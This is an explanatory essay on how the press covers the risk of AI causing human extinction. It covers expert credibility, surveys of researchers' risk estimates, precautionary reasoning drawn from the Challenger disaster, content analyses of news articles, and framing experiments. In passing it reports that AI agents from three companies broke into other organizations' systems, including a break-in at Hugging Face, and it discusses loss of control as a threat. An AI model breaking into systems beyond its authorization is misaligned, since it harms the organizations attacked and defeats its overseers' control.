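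An engineer who trains a language model may know better than anyone how often it ignores instructions, but have no special knowledge of how armies buy software or how quickly legislatures act. Whether an AI system could escape control is largely a question about the system, so the engineer knows more about it than most columnists do. A television interviewer may cover both subjects in five minutes without telling viewers that the guest is an expert on only one of them. *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?* (Linehan, 2026) says in its subheading that the coverage had left readers "uncomfortably short on answers".

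### Four tests and six speakers

An editor deciding whom to call can ask what a person knows about the exact question, what they stand to gain, how their earlier predictions turned out, and whether others with the same knowledge agree.

| Speaker | Relevant knowledge | Interest | Past predictions | Peers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stephen Hawking, physicist | What physics allows, but little about AI | None in the industry, though he advised an institute that studies the danger | Bet, wrongly, that nobody would find the Higgs boson | Russell, an AI expert, co-wrote his warning |
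| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel-winning AI researcher | How neural networks learn | Left Google to speak freely | Right about neural networks, wrong about radiologists | Bengio agrees, LeCun does not |
| Jacob Coxon, junior researcher | What colleagues at two companies think | Gave up a job and became famous | Hardly any in public | Senior researchers backed him |
| Dario Amodei, chief executive | Systems that outsiders have not seen | A large stake in Anthropic | Expected AI to write 90 percent of code sooner than most companies managed | Other chief executives describe similar risks |
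| Emily Bender, linguist | How language models handle words | A book and a reputation built on criticizing the industry | Said that language models cannot reason | LeCun also thinks the risk negligible |
| Philip Ball, science journalist | How science and science reporting work | Earns a living by writing opinions that people want to read | Makes few | Mitchell shares his view of the OpenAI break-in |

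Nobody passes all four. The conflict between knowledge and financial interest is sharpest for Amodei, whose job lets him see unreleased systems and also gives him a fortune that depends on them. An editor who refused to quote anyone with shares in an AI company would lose almost everyone who has worked on the newest models. Editors also have to weigh what Amodei says against what he would gain by saying it. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that he called for a more moderate pace of development after agents from three companies had broken into other organizations' systems. That seems to go against his interest, though columnists who think fear sells AI would disagree.

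Hinton comes closest to avoiding the conflict, since he understands the technology and no longer works for a company that sells it. But he left Google in 2023, and an outsider's knowledge of unreleased systems quickly becomes outdated.

People also have reasons to understate the danger. According to *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), an academic's essay, AI researchers became wary of bold forecasts after the "AI winters", when earlier promises had given the field a bad name. A professor who predicts a catastrophe that does not come may lose colleagues' respect, and saying nothing carries little risk. The essay describes academics as still a bit more cautious than others, although they now find it hard to name a task that AI will surely not manage soon. Critics outside the field have careers to protect too. Bender, for example, has spent years belittling these machines and would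 find it awkward to discover that they are dangerous.

Coxon was 27 and had little standing of his own. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that his warning became far more explosive when Evan Hubinger, a senior colleague, publicly backed it. But the central claim in Coxon's post was that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and a junior employee who has worked with them at two companies is a good witness to what they believe. Two months earlier, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that AI development might accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control it. The statement mentioned neither extinction nor a date, so it confirmed only part of what Coxon said, but it makes his warning hard to dismiss as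 one nervous employee's opinion. He has worked in the industry too briefly to help much in judging whether his colleagues are right.

Past predictions have a more mixed record than Ball's subheading suggests. In 2016 Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Hospitals still employ radiologists. But Hinton had also worked on neural networks for decades while most of his colleagues thought them a dead end, and he was right. If reporters had judged him then by how many of his peers agreed, they would have ignored him.

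Other forecasts can be checked more systematically. Epoch AI, a research organization, examined how well a group of forecasters, mostly junior AI professionals, had predicted AI progress in 2025. Three-quarters of them had put the chance that AI as capable as people would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, above 10 percent. Their median forecast was mostly accurate on five tests of skills that matter for AI research. So worried people can forecast well, at least over one year and when there is a score to predict, but they had no way to practice forecasting extinction. Some recent forecasts also erred by expecting too little of AI, as with the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

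The same proof has damaged Bender's record but not Ball's. However, Ball makes few predictions that anyone could check, and judging people by their past predictions always favors those who avoid making them.

Peer agreement gives no clear answer either. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Yann LeCun's estimate of the risk as below 0.01 percent, Hinton's as 10 to 20 percent, and Yoshua Bengio's as 20 percent. The three shared a prize for the same work, yet Hinton's and Bengio's estimates are at least a thousand times LeCun's. Paul Christiano puts the risk at 46 percent and Roman Yampolskiy at 99.9. In *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, Lehmann (2026) interviews another longtime insider who rejects the warnings. An editor can therefore find an expert to support almost any estimate.

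Part of the disagreement is about the conditions attached to each estimate. Sergiu Klainerman, a mathematician writing outside his field, lists several estimates in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). In one, Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put the risk of extinction within three years at 70 percent if governments do not regulate AI and companies do not agree to slow down. If someone accepted that figure but saw a 60 percent chance of regulation that would cut the risk to 10 percent, their overall estimate would be 34 percent (0.4 × 70 plus 0.6 × 10), less than half the 70 percent that would probably appear in a headline.

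### What surveys of researchers found

A survey avoids having to choose one expert. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. But the question was about policy, and a researcher might want to slow down because of a 50 percent risk of extinction, a 1 percent risk, or a fear of cyberattacks.

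A larger survey from University College London (UCL) asked more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* concluded that the existential threat was not the main worry for most of them. The survey has no median probability of extinction, because the researchers answered in their own words. Only about 4 percent of the people invited took part, according to an October 2025 *FAQ* from AI Impacts, which runs a competing survey.

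The UCL team also thinks reporters listen to the wrong people. In a passage quoted by Tech Brew (2025), the team wrote that researchers hold a wide range of views, but "the loud voices of a few powerful people" drown them out. Some of those people lead AI companies and others are only "self-proclaimed 'experts'". The same survey found a modest sign that employers influence researchers' views. Among people in the AI industry, 25 percent thought companies should be free to train AI on any publicly available data, compared with 20 percent of the British public, while academics were more likely than the public to want the creators' permission first.

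The figure newspapers have quoted most often is a median of 5 percent, from October 2023. The research group AI Impacts invited about 20,000 authors from six leading AI conferences and journals to take a survey, and 2,778 answered. One question asked how likely future advances in AI were to cause either human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 people who received that wording gave a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. AI Impacts put the response rate at 15 percent, and had not yet published its 2024 results when it did so. The 5 percent figure therefore predates AI agents that break into other companies and AI systems that solve famous problems in mathematics.

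A minority of very high answers pulled the mean far above the median. Five researchers who answered 1, 2, 5, 13 and 60 percent would produce exactly these two figures. Reporting only that "researchers put the risk at 5 percent" leaves out the person at 60, whose answer contributes more to the mean than the other four combined. IFLScience mistakenly called the 5 percent a mean. It also quoted the survey team's finding that between 41.2 and 51.4 percent of respondents, depending on the wording, saw a risk of around 10 percent or more.

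Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, was invited to take the survey but declined after reading the questions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports his view that many of them were asked from the perspective of people who fear extinction, and that such questions promote the idea that AI is an existential threat. Katja Grace of AI Impacts replied that the survey had asked about such outcomes in four different ways, and that the median answer was 5 percent for three of them and 10 percent for the fourth. This is a good answer to the charge that one loaded question produced the result, but it doesn't address the possibility that other skeptics like Dietterich also declined to take part.

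The answers alone cannot show how much that matters. Half of those who answered gave 5 percent or more. If everyone who did not answer would have given less, only about 7.5 percent of all the researchers invited saw a risk that high. If they would all have given 5 percent or more, 92.5 percent did. Both extremes are very unlikely, but using the median from a survey with a 15 percent response rate to describe the whole group means assuming that the other 85 percent hold similar views. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* shows how much a selected group can differ. People who came to an event on the subject at Harvard answered almost the same question, and their median fell between 40 and 60 percent.

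A large number of matching answers may also be weaker evidence than it seems. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes putting the 2023 question to 241 AI models from 33 developers. The median answer was 10 percent, and nine in ten fell between 3.5 and 15.8 percent, a much narrower range than human experts gave. The models were trained on much of the same text, which presumably includes many articles about Hinton, so their answers are closer to one piece of evidence than to 241. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* also share offices and reading lists, although they can see things for themselves.

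The 2023 survey supports the limited claim that many researchers who published at leading conferences did not think the risk negligible. It cannot show that the risk was 5 percent, because the respondents were experts in building AI, and nobody has a track record of predicting human extinction. It also conflicts with the UCL survey less than the two teams' arguments suggest. A researcher may worry most about other harms and still think there is a real chance of extinction.

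### When equal space misleads

False balance means giving two sides equal space when the evidence or expert opinion behind them is unequal. Two-sided coverage of whether AI could cause human extinction is not false balance, because well-qualified researchers are divided on the question.

Giving both sides equal space would be false balance on some narrower questions. By late 2026, the new mathematical proofs had settled that language models can do more than repeat their training data, so a reporter who gave half an article to the opposite view would be presenting a settled question as open. The same would be true of giving half an article to people who denied that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. People still dispute what the break-in implies about future systems, so an article can report the break-in as fact and then give both interpretations.

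Broadcasters are tempted to stage a lively debate by giving equal time to Yampolskiy, who puts the chance at 99.9 percent, and LeCun, who puts it under 0.01 percent. Most answers in the 2023 survey lie between these two, and the debate would leave out a researcher who thinks the chance is 5 percent and wants more testing. WNYC's *How Extinction Entered the AI Debate*, a radio program of September 2026, discussed this problem with the New Yorker writer Joshua Rothman. He described one narrative that maximizes AI's power and another that minimizes it, and thought both sides risked misunderstanding the technology.

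An editor can reduce the problem by stating how many experts hold a view, as well as who they are. For the view that AI could cause human extinction, the editor would need to say that the best-known survey is from 2023 and that most of the people invited did not reply.

### The bigger the disaster, the lower the bar

The philosopher Huw Price thinks the usual way of weighing experts against each other overlooks how disastrous a failure could be. In 2023 he objected to the Nature editorial urging people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) turned this objection into a general rule that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before people can safely ignore it.

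Price borrows an example from the philosopher Heather Douglas. An emergency room treats many patients for heart attacks they are not having, because missing a real one is so much worse. A criminal court accepts that some guilty people will go free, because convicting an innocent person is so bad. In both cases the side whose error would do more damage has more to prove. Price concludes that dismissing a risk of extinction takes a far stronger case than calling for it to be investigated. He argues that Nature's editors could not have had the expertise to be that certain, and that they attacked the motives of scientists such as Stuart Russell instead of answering their arguments.

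His main historical case is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Cold weather had stiffened the rubber seals, called O-rings, in its booster rockets. Roger Boisjoly and other engineers at Thiokol, the company that supplied the boosters, had foreseen this and argued for hours against launching. A NASA manager asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April, and the company's managers overruled the engineers. NASA management told the official inquiry that it aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the inquiry, found that the agency's engineers put the risk nearer 1 in 100. NASA's shuttles flew 135 missions and were lost on two of them, about 1 in 68.

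For AI, Price suggests a stricter standard. Airlines operate roughly 100,000 flights a day, and about three a year end in a serious accident, which he rounds to one in 10 million flights. He treats this as a very crude upper limit on the risk people should accept from a technology that might kill everyone. A 1-in-10-million chance of losing eight billion people is an expected loss of 800 lives. But passengers accept the danger of flying because they want to get somewhere and because making planes even safer would cost a lot, so a limit for AI would also depend on what AI is worth and what safety costs.

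A precaution is worth taking when it costs less than the probability of the disaster times the loss it would avoid. Suppose a life is worth $1 million, a deliberately low figure (American regulators use more than $10 million). Counting only people alive today, extinction would then be a loss of $8 quadrillion (8,000 trillion). A precaution that removes all of the danger is worth taking if the risk is greater than its cost divided by $8 quadrillion. If it removes only a hundredth of the danger, the risk has to be a hundred times as high. The costs below are invented for illustration.

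| Precaution | Cost | Pays above this risk if it removes all the danger | If it removes a hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A research program | $1 billion | 1 in 8 million | 1 in 80,000 |
| A worldwide pause of one year | $1 trillion | 1 in 8,000 | 1 in 80 |
| The same pause, if delay also costs six million lives | $7 trillion | About 1 in 1,100 | About 1 in 11 |

At LeCun's ceiling of 1 in 10,000, the research program is worth eight times its cost, even if it removes only a hundredth of the danger. The pause is not justified at that level of risk in any of the cases. Someone who puts the risk at 5 percent should support a pause that removes a hundredth of the danger if it costs $1 trillion, but not if it also leads to the six million deaths that Andreessen's argument might attribute to it. At Hinton's lower figure of 10 percent, the pause is narrowly justified even with those deaths. People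 with very different estimates of the risk can therefore support the same cheap precaution. People who agree about the risk can still disagree about an expensive precaution, because they may expect it to do different amounts of harm.

Price also asks whether the people who dismiss the risk have allowed for the chance that they are wrong. If LeCun gave his own reasoning a 99 percent chance of being right and Hinton's a 1 percent chance, the risk would be about 0.11 percent. That is eleven times LeCun's ceiling, and nearly all of it would come from the chance that he is wrong.

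### Invented odds, muggers and the price of waiting

Critics can object that these probabilities are made up. Price replies that the shuttle engineers had no large trials to draw on either, and that doing nothing is also a choice, which people have to make with whatever estimates they have. He is right that refusing to estimate does not avoid the problem. But the shuttle had already flown 24 times, and the engineers had examined seals damaged on some of those flights, whereas nobody has an earlier superintelligence to examine. The calculation helps a little, because 3 and 12 percent are both above 1 in 80, so a reader does not have to decide between them. But the reader still has to guess how much of the danger a pause would remove, which nobody has measured.

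Another objection is called Pascal's mugging. A stranger asks for your wallet and promises to prevent a disaster if you hand it over. You don't believe it, but the stranger can keep making the disaster bigger until even a one-in-a-trillion chance seems worth the money. If the size of a threat alone could lower the probability needed to justify acting on it, anyone with a frightening enough story could stop anything. Price calls this a reasonable point, but answers that people should rely on the expertise of those who raise the alarm, and that the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are nowhere near tiny.

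That answer works for Hinton's 10 percent, but it makes Price's airline standard unnecessary, because a risk anywhere near 10 percent would meet a threshold much higher than 1 in 10 million. If the risk really is around 1 in 10 million, the mugger objection applies again, and someone else could warn that humanity will die in a plague without advanced AI. Nobody can say which warning to act on when the probabilities are that small. The rule is most convincing for risks that are unlikely but not extremely so, and it depends heavily on the experts Ball wants readers to trust less.

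The two men differ most over motives. Price advises institutions to expect experts to bring unwelcome news, and to expect people with interests at stake to attack them for it. He would ignore such attacks unless they bear on the credibility of the advice. Boisjoly had nothing to gain from stopping a launch, but Ball would answer that the experts warning about AI have interests at stake themselves, so the attacks do bear on their advice's credibility.

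The hardest objection to applying the shuttle case to AI is that precaution could have much larger downsides. Thiokol's engineers wanted NASA to wait for warmer weather. Waiting would have done little harm and would almost certainly have prevented the accident, so even a doubtful warning should have been enough. A worldwide halt to AI could cost trillions of dollars and delay medical treatments, and it might fail if one country cheated. In the table, such downsides raise the probability needed to justify action from 1 in 8 million for the research program to 1 in 11 for a weak and costly pause.

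### Taking a risk seriously and passing a law

Price's argument gives a standard for deciding which risks deserve attention. If a risk meets it, newspapers should print the warning, governments should pay for research and interviewers should ask how the speaker arrived at their estimate. Editors should still report that many experts disagree, because a warning can deserve an article without being probably true. Price himself proposes no law. He recommends that people who study the short-term and long-term risks of AI work on them together.

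A particular law has to meet a higher standard, which varies with the law. Its supporters need to show how much danger it would remove, what it would cost, and why a cheaper measure would not work as well. They cannot show any of this by citing researchers' opinions about extinction. A computer scientist may be very good at judging whether a model will obey its instructions but bad at judging whether China would keep a treaty. Sandle reported that a majority of respondents favored slowing down. Their answers combine both kinds of judgment, and only some of those judgments draw on what the respondents study.

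In *Pacing the Frontier*, the employees asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research, so that governments and companies would have that option if they needed it. Developing such tools would cost far less than using them, so a person who puts the risk at 1 percent could sign without agreeing to a pause. Boisjoly's group had made an even more precise request. They recommended against launching below 53 degrees Fahrenheit, the temperature of the coldest earlier launch, which NASA could check with a thermometer.

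## What newspapers print about AI danger

Ball and Bode accuse reporters of spreading doom, while other critics say reporters repeat company announcements. Most of these critics argue from articles they happened to read. A content analysis, which sorts a sample of texts into categories by fixed rules and counts them, can test both complaints. It can also mislead, because much of the result depends on choices the researchers make before counting.

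### How researchers count articles

In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) searched a news database for English-language articles from January 2022 to October 2024 that contained any of 41 AI terms, and found 1.2 million. They kept the 163,314 from national news outlets whose politics an independent website had rated. Their software could collect the text of only 42,853 of these, because most of the others were behind paywalls or had disappeared. They then used GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, to pick out the articles that described some harm from AI, which left 16,312 from 27 countries.

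The categories researchers choose also affect their results. Suppose a newspaper prints ten articles about AI. One warns of extinction, three report chatbots that give wrong answers, four cover job losses and two cover deepfakes. A researcher with a category called "existential risk" finds it in 10 percent of the articles. Another researcher, who counts both the extinction warning and the chatbot errors under "AI safety and failures", gets 40 percent. Both figures are correct, but a reader who saw only the second might overestimate how often the newspaper warns of extinction.

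In the 27-country study, 6.7 percent of the North American articles mentioned existential risks. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used the same news database and the same dates for six countries, but took its categories from a list compiled at MIT. In that study, 20 percent of the American articles fell under "AI system safety, failures and limitations", a category that includes both extinction and unreliable chatbots.

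Then somebody has to read and categorize the articles. If two people do this separately, researchers can check whether the rules are clear enough for both to categorize the articles the same way. The percentage of articles they agree on is a poor test when a category is rare. If two coders each mark 10 of 100 articles as being about extinction, and only five of those articles are the same, they still agree on 90 of the 100. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for agreement expected by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement, and only about 0.45 in this example.

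Two of the researchers in the 27-country study sorted 1,060 descriptions of harm with excellent agreement (an alpha of 0.97). GPT-4o sorted the rest much less reliably, averaging 0.60 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the human coders. Allaham and colleagues therefore reported only six of their 12 categories, those in which GPT-4o found at least 70 percent of the harms that the human coders had placed there. The categories they dropped include the concentration of power, which was Renieris's main worry when the BBC interviewed her about the extinction statement, so their results can't show how often newspapers print that worry.

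### Which dangers appear in the news

The table shows the share of the 16,312 articles that mentioned each kind of risk. The shares add up to more than 100 percent because an article can mention more than one kind.

| Risk | Share of articles | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | 50.6% | Job losses, unstable markets, election deception |
| Legal and rights-related | 32.9% | Loss of privacy, discrimination, copyright |
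| Cognitive | 14.2% | Over-reliance on AI, harm to mental health |
| Content safety | 8.3% | Child abuse images, harassment, help with weapons |
| Existential | 7.2% | Extinction, loss of control |
| Environmental | 1.9% | Energy and water use, mining |

The existential-risk share leaves out some articles about catastrophe. The BBC's report on the extinction statement listed four disaster scenarios, from chemical weapons to human dependence on machines. An article that described all four without mentioning extinction or loss of control would count under content safety, societal and cognitive risks, but not under existential risk.

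Regional differences were modest. Societal risks were the largest category everywhere, reaching 55.6 percent in Africa. They fell to 43 percent in the Middle East, where content safety rose to 15.6 percent. Existential risks appeared in 9 percent of articles in Europe and the Middle East and were rarest in Africa.

The six-country study covers 12,385 articles about harm and gives figures for individual countries. It has the same researchers, database and dates as the first study, so it is not independent confirmation. The number of articles appears under each country's name.

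| Risk | US (7,983) | UK (2,114) | India (1,255) | Australia (561) | Israel (266) | South Africa (206) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental | 37% | 37% | 29% | 35% | 25% | 45% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 31% | 38% | 35% | 39% | 35% | 33% |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 20% | 21% | 16% | 20% | 26% | 24% |
| System safety, failures and limitations | 20% | 19% | 15% | 14% | 21% | 18% |
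| Misinformation | 20% | 18% | 16% | 22% | 15% | 19% |
| Privacy and security | 14% | 15% | 16% | 17% | 19% | 15% |
| Human-computer interaction | 9% | 11% | 8% | 9% | 6% | 8% |

Allaham and colleagues suggest that South Africa's high figure for socioeconomic harm may reflect the importance of social justice there. But 148 of the 206 South African articles came from one outlet, the Daily Maverick, and 190 of the 266 Israeli ones came from the Jerusalem Post, so apparent national differences could reflect one editor's taste. A separate study of 18,032 articles, *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media*, supports this explanation, finding that language attributing a human-like mind to AI varied more by outlet than by region.

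### Left, right and the same word

According to Allaham and colleagues, Brennen and colleagues reported in 2018 that right-leaning British outlets emphasized economics and geopolitics in their AI coverage, while left-leaning ones emphasized discrimination, bias and privacy. Roe and Perkins examined British headlines about ChatGPT and AI in 2023 and found no strong polarization.

The newer studies do find differences between left- and right-wing outlets. Across the 27 countries, existential risks appeared in 9.1 percent of articles from right-wing outlets and 6.8 percent from left-wing ones. Environmental risks appeared in 2.4 percent of left-wing articles and 0.7 percent of right-wing ones. Outlets near the center mentioned most risks less often than either side. In right-wing outlets in Oceania, 23.1 percent of articles mentioned existential risk and 61.5 percent mentioned societal risk.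 Those percentages match three and eight articles out of 13, so the result may rest on very few articles.

The two studies seem to contradict each other on the United States, probably because they categorize risks differently. In the first, right-wing outlets had the highest share for societal risks in the North American coverage, at 58.8 percent. In the second, they had the lowest share for socioeconomic and environmental risks, at 25.7 percent, compared with 36.7 percent on the left. The first study counts political manipulation as a societal risk, while the second puts it under malicious actors and misuse, where right-wing outlets again had the highest share, at 43.1 percent.

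Outlets that mention the same risk may fear opposite things. On misuse, right-wing outlets warned that AI would "push a leftist agenda", while left-wing outlets warned that it would spread far-right conspiracy theories. On discrimination, right-wing outlets wrote about Google's Gemini depicting America's founders as people of color, and left-wing outlets wrote about Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant when a facial recognition error led police to wrongly arrest her. Coverage of system safety also differed in a way that matters for the extinction debate. Articles on the right tended to discuss mass harm and loss of control, while those on the left tended to discuss unreliable chatbots with weak safeguards.

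These examples come from right-wing outlets, which supplied only about 6 percent of the American articles. About a quarter of the right-wing articles came from NewsBusters, a website devoted to exposing liberal bias in the media, which could be expected to find liberal bias in AI as well.

### Is the press full of doom?

Newspapers wrote about the fear of losing control of AI long before ChatGPT. According to *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), Fast and Horvitz examined 30 years of New York Times coverage in 2017 and found growing concern about losing control, alongside hope for benefits such as better health care. Still, the subject was rare in ordinary coverage. For *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) had three graduate students code 208 articles published in the Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal in the year to June 2022. Only a few mentioned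 a threat to humanity's existence, while more than half mentioned that AI did not work well enough.

The 27-country study covers the period when Hinton left Google and the Center for AI Safety published its statement. Even then, existential risks appeared in about 1,180 of its 42,853 articles, or one in 36. The 7.2 percent in the table is higher because it counts only articles that mentioned some harm.

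The best evidence on 2026 comes from CARMA, a firm that measures press coverage for companies' communications departments. *Perceptions of AI* (Sanchis, 2026) evaluated 6,006 articles from January to June in 500 leading outlets. The positive share fell from 57 percent in 2025 to 47 percent, while the negative share rose from 13 to 28 percent. Attention also shifted from the loss of human oversight to more immediate threats such as cybercrime, misinformation and autonomous weapons. The firm's chart of objections to AI has no category for extinction, so CARMA may have counted articles about it under "ethical concerns", the largest category at 32 percent.

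Coverage of narrower subjects can look even more positive. Constructive Institute's *AI in Danish Business Media Coverage in 2025* (2026) reports on 498 articles about AI in Danish companies. Human coders judged 47 percent positive and 32 percent neutral, so at most about a fifth were negative.

North American newspapers are more negative about AI than newspapers in China, India and the Middle East, but they may be more negative about everything. Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, compared articles from 12 outlets across these regions, published from January 2022 to September 2024. Two language models classified each article's tone and summarized its moral in a few keywords. In North America, 33 percent of the articles about AI were negative, compared with 13 to 15 percent in the other regions. Among North American articles mainly about something else, 41 percent were negative.

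That comparison is weaker than it looks. The other articles came from a search for "AI" but had a different main subject, so they may not represent the rest of the newspaper. In the instructions they print, Piper and Pearman also ask the models how AI comes across in the story, which is an awkward question when the article is about something else.

Morals of caution were 15 percentage points more common in North America than elsewhere, and still 5 points more common after the researchers allowed for differences in tone. But these figures also depend on which words the researchers counted as cautionary. Their list includes "trust", "security" and "transparency", so an article whose moral is that a bank won its customers' trust with AI could count as cautionary.

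So the complaint about doom poorly describes what newspapers printed up to June 2026. Readers could still have seen many mentions of existential risk, because newspapers covered AI so often. Simon (2026), in *AI coverage 1, Climate coverage 0*, found AI in around 10 percent of stories from more than 1,600 English-language outlets between January 2025 and June 2026, compared with about 2 percent for climate change. If one AI article in 36 still mentioned existential risk, a newspaper that printed 150 stories a day would mention it about three times a week. None of these samples includes September 2026, when Coxon resigned. Ball and Bode were complaining mainly about that month, and they may be right about it.

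Other critics of the doom stories complain about what reporters leave out. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* found little in-depth reporting on the billionaires who had funded organizations concerned with existential risk. A researcher would have to check whether articles that quote these organizations also name their funders, since counting the risks in an article would not reveal that omission.

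### Does the press repeat company promotion?

Brennen and colleagues called their 2018 study of the British press *An industry-led debate*, and the complaint that industry leads the debate is still common. Straight Arrow's *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what's happening* reports that critics and researchers think company announcements heavily shape the news about AI.

The American sample from 2021 and 2022 is the best evidence for this complaint. Vicsek and colleagues recorded whether each article quoted anyone with a stake in the AI product it described, including university researchers who had worked on it. Four-fifths of the articles did, and a quarter quoted nobody else. Of the articles that quoted only people with a stake, 71 percent emphasized benefits, compared with 12 percent of those that quoted no such people.

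The quotations may not have made the articles favorable, because an article's subject may decide both its sources and its tone. A reporter covering a new product calls its developer, and a reporter covering a wrongful arrest calls the victim's lawyer. The newspaper also mattered. Benefits dominated in 58 percent of the Journal's articles, 38 percent of the Times's and 29 percent of the Post's. Some reporters supplied the criticism themselves. Among articles that quoted only invested people, 38 percent of the Times's emphasized the drawbacks, compared with 7 percent of the Journal's.

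Very enthusiastic language was rare in all three newspapers, usually limited to a sentence or two connected to someone from the industry. Articles about AI falling short of its promises were more common. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* similarly describes newspaper coverage in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil between 2020 and 2023 as more critical than researchers had assumed.

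Executives were still prominent in 2026. Sanchis found that chief executives made up almost half of the people commenting on AI and generated the most positive coverage. A few companies get most of this attention. The firm's earlier study of 12,000 articles from 2025, CARMA's *OpenAI owns the AI conversation* (2026), found that OpenAI received 22 percent of the coverage of companies and Anthropic 4 percent. Sam Altman and Elon Musk together received 60 percent of the coverage of AI leaders. There is therefore good evidence that reporters depend on companies for their sources, but much weaker evidence that they simply repeat what those sources tell them.

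The two complaints also overlap. Bode makes both when he writes that the technology industry "convinced the press" to spread doomsday talk. If he is right, an article in which Altman warns of catastrophe promotes the industry, though most coders would record it as negative. A researcher could test this with Vicsek and colleagues' method by counting how many of the articles that mention extinction quote only people with a stake in an AI company.

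### What the counts leave out

Studies of press coverage seldom separate opinion articles from news, although a scientist's op-ed argues a view and a reporter's account of it describes that view. If 5 percent of news reports about AI mentioned extinction, 30 percent of opinion articles did, and one article in ten was opinion, the combined figure would be 7.5 percent, which is wrong for both kinds of article. The sample of American newspapers from 2021 and 2022 mixes the two. One of its sharpest attacks on AI hype comes from an op-ed by Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who used to lead Google's ethical AI team, and its example of a warning about something "we cannot govern" comes from a Post columnist, Christine Emba.

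Both studies by Allaham and colleagues used only English-language articles, and neither covered Latin America. Indians and South Africans who read the news in another language may see quite different worries. Paywalls also blocked the researchers' software, which tilted the samples toward free articles.

Studies of press coverage mostly leave out video and newsletters. Atasever's *A Representation of AI Technology in Turkish News Media and YouTube Journalism* is an exception, comparing established news outlets with journalists on YouTube. Bode published his complaint on his own subscription website, which a sample of national newspapers would not include. Coxon's warning began as a post on X, where it had more than 110 million views by September 9, according to Axios. Many people must therefore have read it there before they saw it in a newspaper.

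## Whether framing changes what readers believe

Counting articles cannot show whether anyone believed them, so researchers usually run survey experiments. They randomly assign people to read different texts, then compare the groups' opinions. Random assignment should make the groups' opinions similar beforehand, so a large difference afterwards probably comes from the texts.

Few researchers have run such experiments on AI. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviews 251 studies of public attitudes, about 31 of which (12.4 percent) used survey experiments. Many of the 251 studies covered hospital software and driverless cars. Almost none dealt with artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, which is much closer to what Hinton and Yudkowsky warn about.

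### Do extinction headlines crowd out other worries?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the distraction hypothesis on readers, which neither Hanna and Bender nor Nature's editors did. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people. Study 1, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. Study 2, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

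In each study, one group read five headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, another read five about its present harms, and a third read five about its benefits. Each headline came with a short opening text. A control group read no headlines. In Study 1, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. Hoes and Gilardi later suspected that this question mixed likelihood with impact, so in Study 2 they asked how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. Study 3 included all three questions.

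The table shows how much higher or lower people rated each item after reading the extinction headlines, compared with the control group. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if all 69 were false, three or four would probably pass the usual statistical test by chance, so the researchers also applied a stricter version that adjusts for the number of tests. "Clear" means the result passed the stricter test.

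| What people rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe (1 to 5) | +0.28, clear | – | +0.25, clear |
| The same (1 to 10) | – | – | +0.31, uncertain |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18, clear | – | +0.12, uncertain |
| The same (1 to 10) | – | – | +0.14, uncertain |
| Likelihood of present harms (1 to 10) | – | +0.36, uncertain | +0.07, uncertain |
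| Impact of present harms (1 to 10) | – | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, uncertain |

The headlines made people take catastrophe more seriously. A rise of 0.28 is equivalent to 28 of every 100 readers moving up one point and the rest not changing. Concern about present harms mostly either rose slightly or did not change measurably. In Study 3, people thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than catastrophe, and that present harms were more likely, regardless of which headlines they had read.

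The exception is the fall of 0.42 in Study 2, which narrowly failed the stricter test. After reading about extinction, people judged that present harms would matter less if they occurred, as the distraction hypothesis predicts. But they may have been comparing the two. Losing a job looks smaller beside extinction, and a person can give it a lower score without caring less about it. Study 3 was larger and found no such fall, though its figures are compatible with anything from a drop of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. A simple average of the two studies gives a fall of about 0.16 on a ten-point scale. The article's title is therefore slightly too strong, but any distraction of this kind must be small.

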